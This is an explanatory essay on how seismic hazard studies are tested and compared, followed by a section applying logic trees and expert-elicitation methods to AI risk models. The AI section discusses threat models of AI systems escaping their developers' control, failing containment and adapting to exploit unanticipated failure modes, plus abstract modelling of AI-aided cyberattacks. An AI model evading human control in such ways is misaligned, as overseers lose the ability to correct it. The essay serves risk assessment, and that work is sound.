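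Instrumental records don't require interpreting old reports, but Beauval (2008) identifies the short life of recording networks as the main difficulty. In Italy, about fifty years of instrumental records could hardly distinguish between three national hazard studies. *Testing probabilistic seismic hazard estimates against accelerometric data in two countries* counts the recording sites in France and Turkey where ground motion exceeded a chosen acceleration, and compares the count with the distribution the hazard models predict. It also fills gaps in the data with synthetic records made from an earthquake catalogue and a ground-motion model. Testing hazard estimates against these synthetic records partly compares one model with another.

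Tests are also more informative when the model came before the records, because a model fitted to past earthquakes should match them reasonably well. In *A comparison of USGS National Seismic Hazard Maps with observed ground motions*, Mak and Schorlemmer compared four versions of the US maps with shaking since 2000, most of which occurred after the maps came out. Intensity reports gave results comparable to those from instruments, so analysts can use them to test maps in the central and eastern states, where instrumental records are scarce.

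Even a clear pass at 475 years would be weak evidence about the hazard levels that matter to a nuclear plant. Suppose two hazard curves both give 0.10 g at a return period of 475 years, but one has a steepness of k = 2 and the other k = 3. At 10,000 years, the first gives 0.46 g and the second 0.28 g. Records that support one curve at 475 years support the other equally well. Beauval (2011) encourages more testing but asks testers to state all their assumptions, because people might otherwise read too much into the results.

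### Rocks that should have fallen

A precariously balanced boulder that has stood for thousands of years limits how often shaking strong enough to topple it can have occurred. In *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020) studied seven such boulders at Double Rock, on the coast near Diablo Canyon. The boulders sit on former sea stacks, which waves no longer reach because the land rose and sea levels fell.

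The researchers used each boulder's shape to calculate its chance of toppling at different levels of shaking. An older method, which gives each boulder a single toppling threshold, puts these thresholds between 0.23 g and 0.64 g. The researchers also measured beryllium-10, an isotope that builds up in rock exposed to cosmic rays, to find out how long the boulders had been this fragile. Some have stood for at least 20,000 years, according to Parsons (2020), an editor of the journal that published the study.

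The link with a hazard curve is the same integral that gives a structure's failure frequency, with the boulder in place of the structure. In its simplest form:

chance of survival = exp(−toppling frequency × age)

Rood and colleagues rejected every hazard curve that gave the boulders less than a 5% chance of surviving. For a 20,000-year-old boulder, this rules out curves that imply toppling more often than about once in 6,700 years. Rejecting these curves lowered the mean estimate of shaking at an annual frequency of 1 in 10,000 by 27% and narrowed the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles by 49%.

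The 5% cutoff is cruder than Bayes' rule. For example, if three equally weighted hazard curves imply that such a boulder would topple once in 50,000, 10,000 or 5,000 years, its chances of survival are 67%, 14% and 2%. The cutoff removes the third curve and leaves the other two equally weighted, whereas Bayes' rule would give the three curves weights of about 81%, 16% and 2%. The cutoff is probably safer while the fragilities and ages are uncertain, because it does not rely on the calculated difference between 67% and 14% being exact.

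The method can lower the hazard estimate but not raise it, because a standing boulder is evidence only against curves with frequent strong shaking. A fallen boulder is hard to use as evidence for a higher hazard because erosion might have brought it down. The researchers also chose the best candidates among the boulders still standing. If many similar boulders once stood there and most have fallen, the survival of a few is less surprising than a calculation for one boulder suggests.

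Imperial College London's *Earthquake forecasting clues unearthed in strange precariously balanced rocks* lists PG&E as one of the study's funders, and three of the authors worked there. The result favours the company, so an independent check of the rocks' ages and fragilities would be valuable.

The boulders can also be used to check Bird's estimate that a large thrust earthquake strikes near the plant about once in 715 years. At that rate, around 28 such earthquakes would have occurred in 20,000 years. For a boulder of that age to have had at least a 5% chance of surviving them all, each earthquake must have had no more than an 11% chance of toppling it. Such a low chance is hard to reconcile with the shaking of at least 1 g that Bird assumes, unless Double Rock shakes much less than the plant or the oldest boulders are among the sturdiest. In the more moderate version of his argument,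 with an earthquake every 4,200 years, the limit rises to 63%, so the boulders are much weaker evidence against that version.

A later study applied the method at Lovejoy Buttes, near the San Andreas fault. Imperial College London's *‘Rock recorders’ reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for LA* reports another reduction in the estimated hazard. This kind of evidence could not have raised either estimate, so the two reductions do not show that models generally overestimate hazard.

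### The same Swiss sites, twice

Another way to check a hazard study is to repeat it and see how much the results change. Switzerland did this for its four nuclear sites with PEGASOS, a Level 4 study (2000–2004), and the PEGASOS Refinement Project (2008–2013).

Renault, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, describe how the first study surprised the plants' owners by greatly raising the estimated hazard. The owners criticised the study in a series of papers and proposed cutting the estimated shaking by 20%. The Swiss nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, accepted the study's method but found the range of results rather broad. It allowed the cut temporarily and required a follow-up study.

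The second project collected new soil data, used a revised earthquake catalogue and adopted better ground-motion models. For fast vibrations, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of surface shaking fell from a factor of nearly six to about three. But new soil measurements conflicted with each other, so uncertainty about the soil grew, which suggests that the first study had been too confident about it. At the Mühleberg site, the range at 1 in 10,000 was still about sevenfold.

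Some of the narrowing came from a change in method. The project had adjusted its ground-motion models for kappa at the Swiss sites. Further research suggested that the full set of adjustments counted some uncertainty twice, so the project kept only the median adjustments.

ENSI (2015) found that the new mean results were generally lower than the old ones, while the medians were comparable in some cases. In those cases, the later central estimate was well inside the earlier range. In the other cases, a lower mean is not enough to show that the later estimate fell outside that range. If the 95th percentile is six times the 5th and the range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 5th percentile is 59% below the median, so the later estimate could be much lower than the earlier median and still be inside the range.

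If the second project's results stayed inside the first project's range, that would be only weak evidence that the range was right. The four sites shared the same regional models, so they amount to little more than one test. The second project also started from the first one's structure and source models. The NRC warns that earlier studies of a site can anchor experts' judgments, and anchoring would make the two sets of results agree whether or not they were accurate.

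ENSI then rejected the new hazard results. Much of the fall in hazard came from the source model, where the project had expected only minor changes and put in the least effort. The source experts finished in 2011, but the effect of their revisions became obvious only in May 2013, and the schedule left no time for them to reconsider. ENSI judged the source model unacceptable on procedural and technical grounds, but considered the ground-motion and soil models suitable for use with a better source model. swissnuclear (2015), the industry body that ran the project, disputed the decision, arguing that a key role of peer reviewers in a Level 4 study is to follow the work as it happens.

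This rejection is some reassurance that peer review can stop a flawed study, even one done at the highest SSHAC level. However, ENSI could not tell whether other qualified experts following a similar process would have obtained similar ground-motion results. It also asked the project to check the hazard calculation with independent software and experts, but the project declined because it did not consider such checks standard practice. ENSI later required the plants' operators to demonstrate earthquake safety again, in three stages by the end of 2020.

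### Agreement between studies that share their inputs

Two current models of the eastern United States also give different hazard estimates, though they have much in common. *Comparing Site-specific Seismic Hazard Analyses with the National Seismic Hazard Model* (Wong, 2025) compared site studies for 16 important facilities with the 2023 national model. The site studies used the 2012 EPRI source model and the NGA-East ground-motion models. Where earthquakes away from known faults dominate, the hazard on hard rock was about 33% lower on average in the site studies than in the national model, with differences from 4% to 83%. Wong attributes this to how the two source models smooth past earthquakes across a grid. Near known sources such as New Madrid and Charleston, the results were generally within 20% of each other.

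The comparison comes from a conference abstract by consultants who wanted to see whether the national model could replace part of the site-specific work for new reactors. It does not show which model is right. If the figures refer to the level of shaking, a 33% difference would fit inside a range like the refined Swiss one, whose 5th percentile would be about 42% below the median. An 83% difference would be nearly a factor of six, as wide as the whole range in the original Swiss study.

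Disagreement at least proves that one study is wrong, as it did for the conflicting American studies of the 1980s. Agreement is harder to interpret because studies share data, models and experts. Suppose two studies share an error with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the natural logarithm of the shaking, and each also has an independent error of 0.2. The standard deviation of the difference between them is:

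√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28

The standard deviation of each study's own error is:

√(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.45

Comparing the two studies cancels the error they share, so the gap between them understates how far each is likely to be from the truth. If both teams switched to the same smoothing method, the gap would shrink further, but neither estimate would necessarily become more accurate.

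## Using logic trees for rival AI threat models

An AI threat model is an account of how an AI system could lead to serious harm. One model might describe criminals using a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, and another might describe an AI system escaping its developers' control. Experts disagree about how likely such events are, and they can't settle the disagreement by counting past cases because the worst events have never happened.

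Seismologists have a similar problem with rare earthquakes, but no published study appears to have applied their SSHAC process to AI risk. A few AI researchers have weighted rival expert opinions, and others have borrowed methods from nuclear safety.

### Adding pathways and weighting rival models

Misuse and loss of control can both happen, so a study should add their risks, as it would for two faults. Two rival estimates of the misuse risk cannot both be right, so they need weights. Here is an example with invented figures, in events a year:

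| Pathway | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.001 (weight 0.7) | 0.01 (weight 0.3) | 0.0037 |
| Loss of control | 0.0001 (weight 0.6) | 0.02 (weight 0.4) | 0.0081 |
| Total | | | 0.0118 |

The total is about one event every 85 years. Treating misuse and loss of control as rival theories, each with a weight of one half, would give 0.0059 events a year, half the correct total. This mistake is easy to make when people argue about which of the two is the real danger, because that sounds like a choice between theories.

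The example makes a tree with four paths:

| Misuse estimate | Loss-of-control estimate | Events a year | Path weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 0.0011 | 0.42 |
| Higher | Lower | 0.0101 | 0.18 |
| Lower | Higher | 0.0210 | 0.28 |
| Higher | Higher | 0.0300 | 0.12 |

These path weights assume that the two questions are unrelated, but faster progress in AI could make both kinds of event more likely. If the higher estimates are paired as often as the weights allow, the mean stays at 0.0118 but the median falls from 0.0101 to 0.0011.

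Which precaution looks best can also depend on the weights. Suppose one policy would halve the risk of misuse and another, at the same cost, would halve the risk of loss of control. The misuse policy would prevent more events on the two paths where loss of control is rare, which together have 60% of the weight. But in the weighted average over all paths, the loss-of-control policy would prevent 0.0040 events a year, compared with 0.0019 for the misuse policy.

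Some losses of control might be permanent and so could happen only once. For these, the useful number is the chance that one happens at all. Over 50 years, that chance is 0.5% on the lower estimate and 63% on the higher one, which gives a weighted average of 26%. Putting the mean rate of 0.0081 a year into the same formula gives 33%, which is too high because the mean rate includes second and third events that could never occur.

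Adding the probabilities of different pathways works only if the pathways do not overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026), 272 surveyed experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were separate and independent, a 5% chance for each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the list includes both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks", which can overlap. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the use of dangerous capabilities in weapons or cyberattacks as an example of a single risk. The overlap matters less for the survey's main purpose of finding which risks experts consider most serious.

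### Two experts and three disagreements

The closest AI precedent for a logic tree comes from Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They compared the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on AI systems far more capable than people. In their model, a catastrophe requires three disputed things to go wrong. (It also has three other conditions, which they assumed were certain to hold.)

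| What has to go wrong | Chance on Bostrom's view | Chance on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It does not develop safe goals by itself | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the chances gives a 51% probability of catastrophe on Bostrom's views and 10% on Goertzel's. The weights in the table give 25%, and equal weights give 26%.

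The last two results are close because the weights favour Goertzel on the first two questions and Bostrom on the third, and these effects happen to nearly cancel. The weights still matter: if the weight on Bostrom's view of the third question were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the probability would fall to 15%.

Three questions with two answers each make eight paths. The path with the most weight, 57%, combines Goertzel's answers to the first two questions with Bostrom's answer to the third, a position neither man holds. Mixing their answers is reasonable if being right about one question is unrelated to being right about the others. If one of the two is probably right about everything, it makes more sense to weight each expert's answers as a set. Weighting the two sets equally then gives 31% instead of 26%.

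Baum and colleagues chose these numbers themselves after reading the two men's work, and call them illustrative. They note that both experts could be wrong and that other plausible positions could move the answer almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so in seismic terms the tree is missing branches. The tree still shows exactly where the two men disagree, which is more useful than the 25%.

### How newer methods treat disagreement

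More recent work has concentrated on describing each pathway in detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method developed at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation. For a type of cyberattack, they multiply four quantities:

expected damage a year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed and each success does $2 million in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. The team estimates these quantities first for attackers without AI, then for attackers who use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots.

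For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers and can revise them before the team combines the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes how nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the team tried using LLMs as simulated experts and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

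In Murray and colleagues' example, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 scenarios. The team keeps the most important ones and builds a separate model for each. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's summary of the work, reports nine models of AI-aided cyberattacks. The set resembles an earthquake model with nine faults and only one description of each. The experts' ranges express their uncertainty "within the bounds of the model", so they leave out the possibility that an attack would follow steps other than those in the model.

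Another difficulty is that most current models treat their inputs as independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. But an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI system is equally likely to have a 90% chance of success at every step or a 10% chance at every step. The average chance at each step is 50%. Multiplying the five averages gives a 3% chance that the whole attack succeeds, but the correct figure is 30%.

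Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use broad bands for likelihood and severity because exact probabilities would suggest more precision than the evidence allows. When assessors disagree, they examine each other's reasons and select the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating the risk. This is sensible for deciding which dangers need a closer look, but it hides the disagreement. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of each of four steps at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.3. Using the higher figure for each step gives 0.0081 for the whole sequence, and a reader would not know that the first assessor's estimate was 81 times lower.

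Jackson and colleagues come closest to the thinking behind a logic tree. They favour using several models with different assumptions, but leave open how to combine them. They mention Bayesian model averaging as one option, which weights models by how well they predict. Weather forecasters can do this because they soon find out whether a forecast was right. Nobody can score models of AI catastrophe in the same way, so experts would have to set most of the weights by judgment.

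Agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence if the models are independent. Models that use the same experts and capability tests can agree and still be wrong, as can two earthquake studies that share inputs. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends supplementing expert probabilities with other ways of describing uncertainty, because the probabilities are often best guesses.

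### The method on a power grid

Todowede's 2026 study applies the full seismic method to Britain's electricity grid. When a power station or an undersea cable suddenly stops supplying power, the frequency of the mains drops. Todowede treats each failure as an earthquake, with the amount of lost power as its magnitude. An equation for how far the frequency falls replaces the ground-motion model. The calculation adds the contributions of 51 sources, using the same kind of integral as a seismic study.

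Estimates for the grid can be checked against records. Todowede compared the simpler of the two frequency models with 283 past events and corrected its tendency to predict drops that were too large. For drops below 49.2 cycles a second, the final estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the grid operator's independent estimate. The uncertainty is still large for rare events. The 90% range spans a factor of 19 for drops below 49.5 cycles a second and 238 for drops below 48.8.

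Todowede had to change the seismic method in three ways, all of which would matter for AI too:

- The grid's condition changes from hour to hour, whereas the ground beneath a site barely changes. The calculation therefore averages over 71,476 half-hour periods.
- Failures can be linked. On 9 August 2019, a wind farm and a gas plant failed almost together, smaller generators then disconnected, and about a million customers lost power. The model includes 30 pairs of sources that could fail at the same time.
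- Operators respond. Two automatic controls cut the estimated frequency of drops below 48.8 cycles a second from 0.25 a year to 0.02.

Some sources had no recorded failures in the four years of data. Todowede avoided giving them a rate of zero by combining their records with a starting estimate for similar equipment:

rate = (α + n) / (β + T)

Here n is the number of failures in T years, and the starting estimate counts as α failures in β years. If it counts as one failure in 20 years, four years without a failure lower the estimated rate only from 0.050 to 0.042 a year. An analyst could use the same formula for an AI catastrophe, where n is also zero. But no group of similar systems has a long record of failures, so the result would depend almost entirely on the experts' choice of α and β.

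### What AI risk studies could borrow

The easiest practice to adopt is running a sensitivity analysis before the experts start debating. Fixing one question at a time in Baum and colleagues' model gives these probabilities of catastrophe:

| Question | If Bostrom is right | If Goertzel is right |
|---|---|---|
| Can people contain the AI? | 30% | 25% |
| Can people give it safe goals? | 42% | 18% |
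| Will it develop safe goals by itself? | 27% | 14% |

Experts with only a day to talk should spend most of it on whether people can give an AI safe goals. Moving 0.1 of weight between the two views on that question changes the result by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for the question of containment. This ranking depends on the estimates, though. Baum and colleagues gave similar estimates for the two views on containment because they considered only one part of that disagreement.

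A SSHAC study also separates the proponents of a model from the evaluators who weight it. Baum and colleagues similarly judged other people's arguments. They thank Goertzel for comments on a draft but do not mention any from Bostrom. At a SSHAC workshop, both men could have corrected the numbers assigned to their views and questioned each other in front of the evaluators. This seems especially valuable for AI, because many arguments about loss of control are written in prose that somebody has to turn into numbers.

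Recording why a scenario was left out would also help. Murray and colleagues remove unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyist hackers attacking well-guarded defence targets. Better AI could make that combination realistic, and with a recorded reason, a later team would know what to check. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking the evidence and level of confidence behind every assumption for the same purpose. These decisions deserve checking because even a small weight on a rejected model could greatly raise the mean, as at Diablo Canyon.

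Continuous peer review would probably be the most expensive practice to copy. SaferAI has one expert review each model of the risk without AI. To test this process, Murray and colleagues gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. SSHAC studies could use the same test on their own reviewers. But the test involved only one person, and a wrong number is easier to notice than a missing scenario. A panel that follows the work from the start has more chances to ask what the team has left out, and can ask before the team builds the rest of its work around the omission.

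### Where earthquakes are a poor guide

Seismologists who disagree about faults and ground motion still use the same hazard integral, but AI researchers have no such shared equation. Jackson and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and several other structures, with no consensus about which suits which risk. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it. Rival models may even calculate different quantities, such as yearly damage in dollars and the probability that people permanently lose control. A team cannot average these, so it would have to agree on a common measure before discussing weights.

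AI studies also lack an equivalent of the background zone for undiscovered faults. Participants in the workshop warned that many current methods may give only a lower limit on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A team could add an allowance for the rest, but its size would be hard to choose. Small earthquakes can indicate the rate of large ones, but nobody has shown that minor AI incidents can indicate the rate of catastrophes.

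Experiments can fill some of the gaps in the data. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better people perform a task, such as a hacking challenge, with an AI system's help. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a risk model's estimates. This can test the estimate for one step of an attack, but not the estimates of how many people would attempt it or whether defenders would stop them.

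The biggest difference from earthquakes may be that attackers adapt. Suppose they make ten attempts a year and can choose between a route that works 10% of the time and one that works 8% of the time. They pick the better route and succeed once a year on average. If defenders cut its success rate to 1%, a calculation that assumes attackers keep using it predicts 0.1 successes a year. But attackers who switch to the other route will succeed 0.8 times a year. An AI system trying to avoid human control might adapt as well. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that such a system could find and exploit failure modes its designers had not anticipated.

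Publishing a logic tree is also riskier when attackers can adapt to it. EPRI could publish the branches and weights of its earthquake model without affecting earthquakes, but a detailed tree for a biological attack might help someone carry one out. Jackson and colleagues propose sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies, though fewer outsiders could then check the weights.

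AI developers, like the owners of nuclear plants, have a commercial interest in low risk estimates. A developer could pay for its own study, as PG&E did, but it should not choose the reviewers, and a regulator should be able to repeat the work. Participants in the workshop said the same organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Simulated experts raise a further problem, because a team that uses them relies on the same kind of system it is assessing.

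The time a study takes may be the hardest limit to overcome. The Diablo Canyon study took nearly four years, while Epoch AI (2026) found that the leading AI model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. A full study of one AI model would be out of date long before it was finished.

One way around this is to separate the slow work from the fast, as the eastern nuclear plants did by sharing a regional model and adding only local details. An AI study could spend its time on the pathways, attackers and defences, and add each new model's capabilities at the end. SaferAI's method already works roughly this way. Experts estimate in advance how the risk would change if an AI system could solve progressively harder test problems, so a new model's risk can be estimated quickly from its test score.

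Those estimates are least reliable for a model that can solve even the hardest problem on the test, which is when accuracy matters most. The shared part of the study would also go out of date much faster than a model of earthquakes. Most workshop participants wanted updates after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, instead of only at fixed intervals.
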